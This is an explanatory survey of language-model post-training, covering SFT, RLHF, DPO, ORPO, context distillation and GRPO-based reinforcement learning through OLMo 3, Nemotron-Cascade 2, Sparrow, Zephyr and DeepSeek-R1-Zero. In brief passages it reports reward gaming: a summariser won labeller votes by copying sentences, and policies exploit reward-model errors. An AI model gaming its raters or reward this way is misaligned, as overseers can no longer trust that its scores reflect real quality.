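| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
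| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

MATH understates what DPO and reinforcement learning add, because SFT had already brought the MATH score close to its ceiling. The two later stages together raised it by only 0.6 points, on a test where repeated runs of the same model typically differ by about 0.25. On the harder AIME problems, they added almost 12 points.

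No stage improved everything. DPO raised chat quality by 9.5 points, well beyond the usual variation of about 1.2, but made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the instruction score, but by step 2,300 it had erased all of DPO's gain in chat quality. A developer who cared mainly about conversation might reasonably have stopped after DPO.

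The table doesn't show how much SFT added, because the team tested base models on a different set of tasks. The 32B model scored 43.8 on MATH before SFT and 95.6 after, but the two scores come from different test procedures. The SFT data had grown to about 2.25 million examples, with reasoning written by other models such as QwQ-32B. At this scale, SFT teaches the model a stronger model's ways of solving problems as well as the manner of an assistant.

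DPO helped more than the team had expected. *Olmo 3*, an account of the project in the AI newsletter Interconnects, attributes this to the consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which came from two different models. On this view, the model learns from the contrast, so the chosen answer need not be outstanding. The account also suggests, more tentatively, that DPO makes the model less rigid after SFT and helps it settle on more stable ways of reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it came straight after SFT, so part of DPO's benefit appears only in the scores after reinforcement learning.

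Post-training also takes a larger share of the effort than it once did. For InstructGPT, SFT and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much computation as pre-training. For the first 32B OLMo 3 Think, the three base-model stages took about 47 days and post-training took 9, including repeated trial runs and delays. A longer reinforcement-learning run took another 21 days, on 224 processors rather than the main cluster's 1,024.

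### Nemotron-Cascade 2 and the order of stages

At the chip company NVIDIA, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe a pipeline with one round of SFT and seven further stages. Their model has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for any one token. The SFT data comes to more than 20 million examples, mostly with answers from other models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Only about 4,000 of these examples teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. The later stages run in this order:

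1. Reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check, such as a limit of 200 words.
2. Reinforcement learning on science questions, tool use and structured output together.
3. Distillation from several specialised versions of the model.
4. RLHF.
5. Reinforcement learning on long documents.
6. Reinforcement learning on competitive programming.
7. Reinforcement learning on software engineering.

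The reinforcement-learning stages use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which does without PPO's value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, usually 16 here, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers to a prompt pass a test, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. During the instruction-following stage, NVIDIA filters out prompts on which all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, because no answer scores better than the others.

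Training on one skill can erode another. NVIDIA found that some training on verifiable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and hurt its maths, while RLHF could weaken instruction-following. The distillation stage is meant to recover such losses, using three teachers. The maths teacher is the SFT model before any reinforcement learning, and the other two were trained from that model. The teacher for human preferences went straight from SFT to RLHF, and the third teacher comes from the end of the second stage in the list.

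The current model, the student, writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of task then judges every token in it:

advantage of a token = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.10, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. The advantage is negative if the teacher gives the token a lower probability than the student does. The training is on-policy because the student generates the text, and it provides a signal at every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

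In a direct comparison on ArenaHard v2, a test of chat quality on difficult requests, 52 steps of distillation raised the score for hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5. RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160 steps. The two methods scored about the same on creative writing, at 71.0 and 71.2. These results don't show that distillation can replace RLHF, because one of the teachers was itself trained with RLHF, and the 52 steps don't include that training.

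A few months earlier, NVIDIA had used a different order in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). RLHF came directly after SFT because it made answers less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within a fixed length. In the 2026 version, instruction-following training comes first. Yang and colleagues found that this training could damage the qualities people like, whereas RLHF afterwards did almost no harm to instruction-following. They conclude that no order is best for every model, and attribute the change in order partly to better SFT data and harder reinforcement-learning tasks.

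Other developers order the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, reports that the open model Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage. OLMo 3 Think went through DPO before reinforcement learning.

Human preferences now play a small part in such a pipeline. In Nemotron-Cascade 2 they enter mainly through RLHF, which lasts about 30 steps, compared with about 180 for the instruction-following stage. The RLHF data includes two collections of human judgements, HelpSteer3 and votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, along with synthetic safety examples. The reward model is a large language model that writes a comparison of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. NVIDIA applies a KL penalty in this stage to protect the model's other abilities, and sets it to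 zero in the earlier stages where answers can be checked. The preferences also reach the model indirectly, through the distillation teacher trained with RLHF.

This post-training made a substantial difference. NVIDIA had already released another finished model, Nemotron-3-Nano, built on the same base. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 87.2 on a programming test, compared with 68.3 for the older model, and 83.5 on ArenaHard, compared with 67.7. On AIME 2025 the gap was only about 3 points, because the older model already scored 89.1.

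### What SFT and reinforcement learning do differently

Scores after each stage can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data, because both change between stages. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and RL on the same two tasks, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open Meta model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression worth 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets.

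Each task had a rule that changed between training and testing. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with left and right. In every case the model first received a short round of SFT, then either more SFT or reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy under the changed rule, text versions | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
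|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The versions with images showed the same pattern. More SFT made the model so dependent on the rule in its examples that it lost almost all its ability to navigate with left and right. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct outcomes, improved performance under both rules.

The title claims more than the experiment supports. The experiment covered one model and two narrow tasks, and all the SFT examples followed a single rule. Examples with several rules might have taught the model to read the rule before applying it. In the card game, reinforcement learning gained only 3.5 points. It also needed SFT to get started. When the researchers applied it to the untuned model, every attempt failed because the model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn useful rewards. DeepSeek reported success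 without SFT in the same month, but with a much stronger base model. Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the changed rule once the starting model had overfitted.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied a different kind of damage, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on maths, science questions or tool use, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with many different settings for each, and tested it on unrelated tasks. At similar levels of success on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged the old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did. They found the same result with a robot-control model.

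How much the model forgot depended mainly on how far it had moved, measured by the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task. This distance explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and about 96% in a small artificial task. The artificial task shows why SFT can move a model further than reinforcement learning does. A network sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it answers with any even digit for an even one, or any odd digit for an odd one. If the network already tends to answer 4 for even digits, SFT on labels that always give 0 forces it to abandon a correct answer for another correct answer. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and rewards the 4, so the network has to change very little.

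The researchers then wrote SFT labels that solved the task with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore comes from example answers that are far from what the model would have written, not from SFT itself. This is a risk when people or other models supply the answers.

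These results come from small models, and the Qwen model had already been through post-training, so they don't show what happens when a base model first learns to be an assistant. That training is meant to change the model's behaviour a lot. Reinforcement learning can also weaken abilities the model already has. The best maths teacher for Nemotron-Cascade 2 was the SFT model, because the stages that followed could reduce its maths ability. NVIDIA reports that training one domain at a time rarely does much harm to earlier ones, but over a long series of stages the small losses still needed repair.

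### Why a stage's contribution depends on the others

Suppose a base model scores 20 on some test. SFT alone raises the score to 70, reinforcement learning alone raises it to 65, and both together raise it to 75. Reinforcement learning therefore adds 45 points without SFT but only 5 after it, because the two stages provide much of the same improvement. A developer could skip either stage and lose at most 10 points, but skipping both would lose 55.

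A stage can also contribute more than it seems to when it is first added. Suppose a base model scores 20, and reinforcement learning alone doesn't improve it because the model never produces an answer worth rewarding. SFT alone raises the score to 50, and both together raise it to 80. Adding SFT to the base model raises the score by 30 points, but removing it from the full pipeline lowers the score by 60. The card game in Chu and colleagues' paper follows this pattern, as does DPO in OLMo 3 to a lesser degree.

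A stage can also have benefits that its own score doesn't measure. OpenAI needed an SFT model before customers would send it many instructions, and NVIDIA needed RLHF to make one of its teacher models. Developers also choose each stage's data and settings to suit the model produced by the previous stage, so removing a stage without adjusting the others may give a worse result than a pipeline designed without it.

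If a stage adds little in one pipeline, that is therefore only weak evidence that another pipeline can skip it. A base model that has seen few instructions may gain far more from SFT than OLMo 3 would, and a model with weaker SFT data may depend more on RLHF. A fair test would involve removing the stage, adjusting the remaining ones, and comparing the finished models with and without it on both harmful and ordinary requests.

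## Can supervised fine-tuning be skipped before training on human preferences?

In 2019, three years before InstructGPT, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind. They used reinforcement learning from human preferences to teach GPT-2 to summarise, starting once from the pre-trained model and once from a copy first fine-tuned on reference summaries written by people. Labellers preferred the model that had skipped SFT, apparently because it copied whole sentences from the source text.

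### Summaries with and without SFT

The experiment used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and two datasets: news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit. For each text, labellers saw four summaries and picked the best. The researchers collected about 60,000 of these judgements for each model and retrained the reward model at intervals as the policy improved. In the run without SFT, the policy saw the articles and posts but never the reference summaries. For the final comparisons, three labellers compared summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided.

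| How often labellers preferred the model trained only with RL | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| To pre-trained GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| To GPT-2 after SFT only | 97% | 80% |
| To GPT-2 after SFT and then RL | 80% | 74% |
| To the reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| To the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last two rows are reason for caution, because a model this small was unlikely to summarise better than people, and it lost to a program that only output the opening sentences. Ziegler and colleagues found that the RL-only model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the figures were 6% and 30%.

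ROUGE, an automatic score for how much of a summary's wording overlaps with the reference, ranked the models differently. On the news articles, SFT followed by RL averaged 31.6, SFT alone 31.1 and RL alone 28.7. But overlap with the reference is a weak indicator of whether a summary is true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for claims that the source didn't support. The RL-only model was accurate in 26 of 30 on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news, compared with 11 and 20 for SFT followed by RL. The models with SFT paraphrased, and often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together.

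Copying was therefore an easy way to be accurate. Pre-trained GPT-2 already copied now and then, and its copied summaries were accurate, so training made copying more common. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labellers only checked for copying because it was quick, and that quality control missed this.

Reinforcement learning worked here without SFT, even though GPT-2, when prompted with "TL;DR:", initially gave an accurate summary in only 6 of 30 cases in each collection. SFT mainly affected which kind of summary the model learned to produce. The policy without SFT moved towards the highest-scoring behaviour it was already capable of, while the one with SFT kept writing its own sentences and made more mistakes. A developer who wanted summaries in the model's own words could reasonably prefer the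 policy with SFT, even though it got fewer votes.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 judgements to one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large. The researchers agreed with the labellers' choice among four Reddit summaries only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

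The same paper includes two tasks in which GPT-2 continued a passage from a book in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the trained model to its starting point in 88% and 86% of cases, after training on only 5,000 judgements for each style. The researchers had first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a large collection of books, but they had not selected happy or vivid continuations for it to imitate. The model learned what book text is like from this fine-tuning and learned the style from the preference training.

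### Anthropic's prompted assistant

Two years later, Anthropic began work on a general assistant without collecting demonstrations from contractors. Instead, it used a prompt of fourteen invented conversations. Askell and colleagues wrote the prompt in an ad hoc way, before they had built any evaluations, and did not tune it for good scores.

Contractors compared the models by talking to two at a time and choosing the more helpful and honest answer to each message. Anthropic collected about 6,000 of these choices. With the full prompt, the 200-million-parameter model won 16% of its comparisons with the 52-billion-parameter model. The models with 800 million, 3 billion and 13 billion parameters won 25%, 34% and 45%. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were so close. They suspect that the contractors, who had brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, could not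 reliably tell them apart.

Contractors slightly preferred models given the full prompt to those given a shorter one with a single example conversation. With the shorter prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model won 44% of comparisons with its fully prompted counterpart, and the 52-billion-parameter model won 47%. The thirteen additional conversations in the full prompt therefore made little noticeable difference for the largest model. Anthropic didn't include unprompted models in these tests, so the results don't show how much the first conversation contributed. It may have provided most of the benefit by establishing who was speaking and when a reply should end.

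The prompt lowered the smaller models' scores on two Python programming tests but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. Askell and colleagues think the long text confused the small models. Larger models also gained more from the prompt on about 200 pairs of answers that the researchers wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A prompt that can replace SFT for one base model may therefore be useless for a smaller one trained on the same text.

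### How context distillation works

Anthropic used context distillation to transfer the prompt's effect into the weights. The loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The original model reads the prompt and then the text, and assigns probabilities to the next token at each position. The new model reads only the text and learns to match those probabilities.

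Suppose a user has just asked why the sky is blue, and the next token can only begin an answer or begin another question. With the prompt, the original model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Without it, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at the start of training is then

0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.36

Context distillation trains the new model to match the whole distribution that the prompted model produces, including its uncertainty. If the prompted model gives an answer a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.09 when the new model gives it 0.6, falls to zero at 0.8, and rises to 0.14 at 0.95. In SFT on a demonstration, by contrast, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the demonstrated token approaches 1.

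The texts needn't be conversations with an assistant. Askell and colleagues used half ordinary pre-training text and half questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, with the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" added. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model once over each text with the prompt in front, and stored the 50 most likely next tokens at every position and their probabilities. The loss then compared probabilities across 51 categories, one for each of those tokens and one for all other tokens combined. For the later assistant, Bai and colleagues used 350 million tokens in this way, less than 0.1% of the 400 billion used in pre-training.

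Distillation worked better than fine-tuning directly on the fourteen conversations, although its advantage shrank considerably when the researchers also gave both models a short prompt of two conversations. Askell and colleagues report that contractors preferred the model with the full prompt to its distilled version about 53% of the time, though the figure is 54% in their table of win rates. They call this weak evidence that distillation is slightly worse than keeping the full prompt.

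Context distillation replaces SFT but is still a form of supervised training. It changes the weights before any reinforcement learning, and half of its data consists of questions followed by good answers. Those answers were used only as input text, though, and the prompted model supplied the training targets. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, supplied the targets for every size, so the smaller models also picked up some of its behaviour.

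### RLHF from the distilled model

Bai and colleagues started all their policies from context-distilled models. They say that their fine-tuning, unlike InstructGPT's, is purely reinforcement learning, and that context distillation is much closer to prompting. In their view, the only essential steps are collecting human feedback, training a preference model (their name for a reward model) on it, and RLHF.

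An SFT model normally also writes the answers that people compare. Anthropic instead used a series of models for this, switching to better ones as they became available.

| Source of the answers | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| The distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The distilled model, with a reward model choosing its best answer | 52,000 | 2,000 |
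| A succession of models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

For the second batch, the distilled model usually wrote 16 answers and a reward model trained on the first batch picked one. This raises quality without training the policy further. If one answer in ten is good, a set of 16 contains at least one good answer about 81% of the time. For the third batch, Anthropic trained new reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks and gave the crowdworkers the latest ones.

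Comparisons of the later answers improved training. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch, and another with the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Comparisons of an imperfect starting model's answers can therefore be good enough to train a better model, whose answers then make better comparisons.

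The reward model did not come from an SFT model either. Anthropic trained a plain language model first on preferences already present on the web, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reversed vandalism on Wikipedia, and then on the crowdworkers' comparisons. The full procedure therefore had more steps than the three Bai and colleagues call essential, but no step required people to write ideal replies to thousands of requests.

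Anthropic's KL penalty was tiny, seldom exceeding 0.1 points of reward, because its weight was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100. Bai and colleagues suggest that it might have been unnecessary. If so, the distilled model mattered mainly as the policy's starting point and hardly at all as its reference model.

The initial model still affected the result. For much of training, the reward increased in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, so doubling the gain required four times the divergence. Drawing many answers from the initial model and keeping the best produces a similar pattern. Bai and colleagues therefore conjecture that, in this range, RLHF mostly concentrates the model on things it can already do. If they are right, skipping SFT preserves usefulness only to the extent that the prompted model can already produce the desired answers.

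Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with a high-quality assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the replies of Anthropic's final model over the writers' replies about 57% of the time. The researchers advise caution because the test wasn't adversarial and may not reflect real tasks. But if users can prefer a model's replies to good human examples, training the model to imitate such examples more closely before RLHF may not improve the final model.

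### Where Sparrow's training began

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes Sparrow, an assistant that answers questions and can support its answers with Google searches. The researchers also started with a prompt, placing a handwritten conversation before the user's messages and letting Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, continue it. They used separate prompts for searches. Even without further training, this model gave correctly formatted replies most of the time.

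People compared the prompted model's replies, and later those of improved versions. These conversations produced almost 50,000 comparisons, and another 23,000 came from an earlier DeepMind system. DeepMind then made an SFT model by training Chinchilla on the replies people had preferred and on conversations in which the assistant had behaved well. Prompting a model and selecting from its replies thus replaced the contractor-written demonstrations used for InstructGPT, but the pipeline still included SFT.

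The paper's section on reinforcement learning says that the researchers tried starting from both Chinchilla and the SFT model, and that Sparrow itself started from the SFT model. The overview at the start of the methods section mentions the prompted Chinchilla as the starting point, while the section on SFT calls the SFT model a better one. In a separate set of experiments, which varied the rewards and the training conversations, all the policies started from Chinchilla. Consistent with the use of both, the appendix describes a KL penalty towards the initial model, "SFT or Chinchilla".

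The Chinchilla runs by Glaese and colleagues show that reinforcement learning on human preferences could work without SFT. Rewarding only human preference greatly increased how often people preferred the trained model to the prompted Chinchilla it came from. The researchers kept the prompts during reinforcement learning and gave a large negative reward to badly formatted replies, so the policy had help with format from the start.

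These runs don't show that skipping SFT works as well as including it. Glaese and colleagues tried both starting points and chose SFT for the final system, which is some evidence in its favour. They describe SFT as better, but that passage gives no scores for two policies that differ only in their starting point, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The reinforcement learning also updated only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers, which may have made a good starting point matter more than it would when training the whole network.

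### The objection that nobody had compared them

In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari and colleagues object that no controlled comparison supported claims about the need for SFT before RLHF. Anthropic succeeded without written demonstrations and OpenAI succeeded with them, but this doesn't settle the question because the two companies also used different base models, contractors, prompts and reward models. Any of these might explain a difference in their results.

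Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment addresses part of the objection, because it used the same base model and about the same number of judgements with and without SFT. But each policy had its own reward model, because the labellers judged answers from that policy as it changed. The preference for copying also distorted the result, and the experiment tested only a narrow task for which "TL;DR:" was an unusually good prompt. A convincing test for a general assistant would compare prompted, distilled and SFT starts using the same base model, requests and amount of feedback, with the settings, including the KL penalty, tuned separately for each.

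### Direct preference optimisation without SFT

In all these projects, the policy wrote its own answers during training. DPO instead uses a fixed collection of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues took the expression for the reward that follows from the best policy under a KL penalty and put it into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the loss

L_DPO = − log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

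Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. At the start, π and π_ref are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the logarithms becomes log 4, or 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Further training widens the difference, giving less weight to pairs where it is already large.

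DPO is normally used after SFT, with the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference. If no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues advise making one by training the base model on the preferred answers in the comparison data. This brings the reference closer to the model that produced those answers, which is a different model and may be unknown. The developer still has to do SFT, but doesn't need to collect a separate set of demonstrations.

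In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They started from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. For SFT they used about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. For DPO they used 64,000 prompts with four models' answers, each scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

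With the full recipe, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades replies to two-turn requests. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and had gone through RLHF, scored 6.86. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to Mistral 7B for one pass through the data, the result was very poor, and they concluded that without SFT the models "are not able to learn at all from feedback". Adding SFT first produced a significant improvement on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

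That conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covers one base model and one collection of comparisons. The published peak learning rate for DPO was only one-fortieth of that for SFT, which suits a model that already behaves like an assistant but may be too low to turn a base model into one in a single pass. The paper also describes the failure as replicating a result from InstructGPT, but InstructGPT began reinforcement learning from a model that had gone through some SFT. The test didn't include comparisons of Mistral's own answers, so it doesn't show whether feedback on those would have worked better. The experiment is good evidence against using this recipe on a base model, but weaker evidence against preference training from base models in general.

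### Why fixed pairs need a better start

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two answers. If both begin with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly, so training doesn't directly teach the model to say them. Broader features that the answers share also cancel, though less exactly. In Zephyr's data, both answers in a pair normally came from models trained to respond to requests. Their shared behaviors, such as replying to the user instead of adding more questions, were largely what a base model still had to learn, but comparing the answers provided little signal about them.

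The request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old shows the effect. Suppose a base model continues the prompt with further questions with probability 0.990, a plain explanation with probability 0.006 and an explanation full of technical terms with probability 0.004. The training pair prefers the plain explanation to the technical one. With β at 0.1, DPO can reduce its loss from 0.69 to 0.49 by making the technical explanation a hundred times rarer, without making the plain one more likely. The user still gets further questions over 99% of the time.

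In reinforcement learning, this problem shows up in the policy's own samples. Out of 1,000 samples, about 990 will be lists of questions and 10 will be explanations. If the reward model gives an explanation 1 point and a list of questions 0, the average reward is 0.01. Each explanation is then 0.99 above the average and each list is 0.01 below it. Training makes explanations more likely, so the next round contains more of them. The policy gets feedback on what it does, including mistakes that nobody thought to put into a dataset.

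This advantage depends on the policy producing some explanations and the reward model scoring lists of questions low, which it may not do if people never compared such lists with answers. Fixed pairs also have an advantage, since they can include an excellent answer that the base model would almost never have written. But DPO uses that answer only in contrast with another one, whereas SFT trains the model to write each token of it, and so teaches the shared features that the comparison leaves out.

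For the same reason, success with DPO after SFT is weak evidence about whether DPO works from a base model. OLMo 3, for instance, could already reply to prompts when its DPO stage began, so it only had to learn the difference between two adequate answers.

### Merging the two steps

If fixed pairs need an SFT signal, one option is to provide both at once. *ORPO* (2024) introduces odds ratio preference optimisation, which trains a base model on preferred and rejected answers in a single stage and needs no reference model. Its loss has two parts:

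L_ORPO = L_SFT(y_w) + λ L_OR

L_OR = − log σ( log[ odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ] )

The first part is the usual SFT loss on the preferred answer. The second part compares the odds of the two answers. The odds of an answer are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The number λ sets the weight of the second part.

If the model gives the preferred answer an average probability of 0.5 per token and the rejected answer 0.4, their odds are 1 and 0.67. The ratio is 1.5, which makes the second part of the loss 0.51. Both parts fall when the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the second also falls when the rejected answer becomes less likely. In the moon-landing example, the model could no longer reach a low loss by making the technical explanation rare while continuing to write questions, because the SFT part would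 stay high until the model gave the plain explanation a high probability.

Two versions of Mistral trained in this way scored 7.23 and 7.32 on MT-Bench, close to Zephyr's 7.34. They won 11.33% and 12.20% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a much stronger opponent than the original test, so these figures can't be compared with Zephyr's 90.6% on the original. In experiments with models of several sizes, ORPO's answers consistently beat those from SFT and RLHF when judged by a reward model rather than by people, and its win rate against DPO increased with model size. *ORPO* acknowledges that its comparisons covered only a limited range of preference methods.

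ORPO removes SFT as a separate stage but keeps its loss, so it isn't evidence that a base model can skip imitation. It does save a training run and a separate set of demonstrations, but the preferred answers have to be good enough to imitate. In DPO after SFT, a mediocre preferred answer can still be useful if the rejected one is worse, but in ORPO the model also learns to write the mediocre answer.

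## Can reinforcement learning on checkable answers start from a base model?

In the failed Zephyr run, a base model learned from a fixed set of comparisons between other models' answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own answers, and a program judges them, so a developer can run millions of attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained this way directly from a base model, with no SFT. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, describes the method. Researchers now call reinforcement learning from a base model without prior SFT "zero RL".

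### The base model, the template and the rewards

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for any one token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It put every question into a short template. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in which the assistant thinks first and then answers, and it specifies the tags that should enclose each part. The question follows as the user's line, and the model writes the assistant's reply. DeepSeek left out any advice on how to reason because it wanted to see what the training would produce by itself.

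Each answer could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. To assess accuracy, a program compared a mathematical answer with the known solution or ran submitted code against a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies exploit the reward models' errors in long training runs, and because retraining those models requires more computation.

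*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the models' reasoning, reports only that the training questions came from unknown sources. DeepSeek's fuller account lists about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to check automatically. The list may be incomplete for R1-Zero, because it totals about 80,000 questions and the training figures imply about 208,000. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, which Guo and colleagues equate with 1.6 passes through the data.

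The policy generated 16 answers to each question, about 5.3 million over the run. That is roughly 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The run used 512 processors for about 198 hours. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, excluding the base model's pre-training.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek used GRPO, the algorithm that NVIDIA later used for Nemotron-Cascade 2, with the same group-based advantage, written A_i here. For a question q and a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, training maximises the following quantity, averaged over questions:

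(1/G) Σ_i [ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i ]

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer o_i under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping works as in PPO, with ε setting the range. D_i estimates the KL divergence from the reference model:

D_i = π_ref(o_i|q) / π(o_i|q) − log( π_ref(o_i|q) / π(o_i|q) ) − 1

It is zero when the policy and the reference model give the answer the same probability, and 0.31 when the policy's probability is half the reference model's.

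A group of four shows how the two rewards combine. The mean of the totals is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.71.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Correct, without the tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, with the tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, without the tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

A correct answer without the required tags earns no more reward than a wrong answer with them. This matters little if the base model learns the format quickly, but it can hinder its training if it doesn't.

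When all the answers have the right format, their rewards differ only in accuracy, and GRPO gives a correct answer a larger advantage the rarer it is in its group. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes only the KL penalty. (The model can still learn the format from a group of wrong answers if some have the tags and others don't.) At R1-Zero's initial AIME success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 has a 7% chance of containing no correct answer. At 1% the chance is 85%, and at 0.1% it is 98%, so a base model with little coverage would waste nearly all its attempts.

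Guo and colleagues argue that PPO's value model is especially hard to train for long reasoning, because the policy may later reject what it has written. They also note that PPO's penalty adds up over the tokens, which may discourage long answers. In their test on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after tuning.

DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The KL penalty therefore slowed changes to the policy but didn't keep it close to the base model, so the formula for the best policy under a fixed reference doesn't describe which policies such a run can reach.

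### What R1-Zero gained and what it lost

DeepSeek had already used SFT and reinforcement learning to turn the same base model into DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant, so readers can compare two kinds of post-training from one starting point.

| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | not given | 95.9 | 90.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | not given | 75.8 | 59.1 |
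| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 64.4 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| IF-Eval (precise instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | not given | 12.2 | 49.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat quality) | not given | 24.7 | 70.0 |

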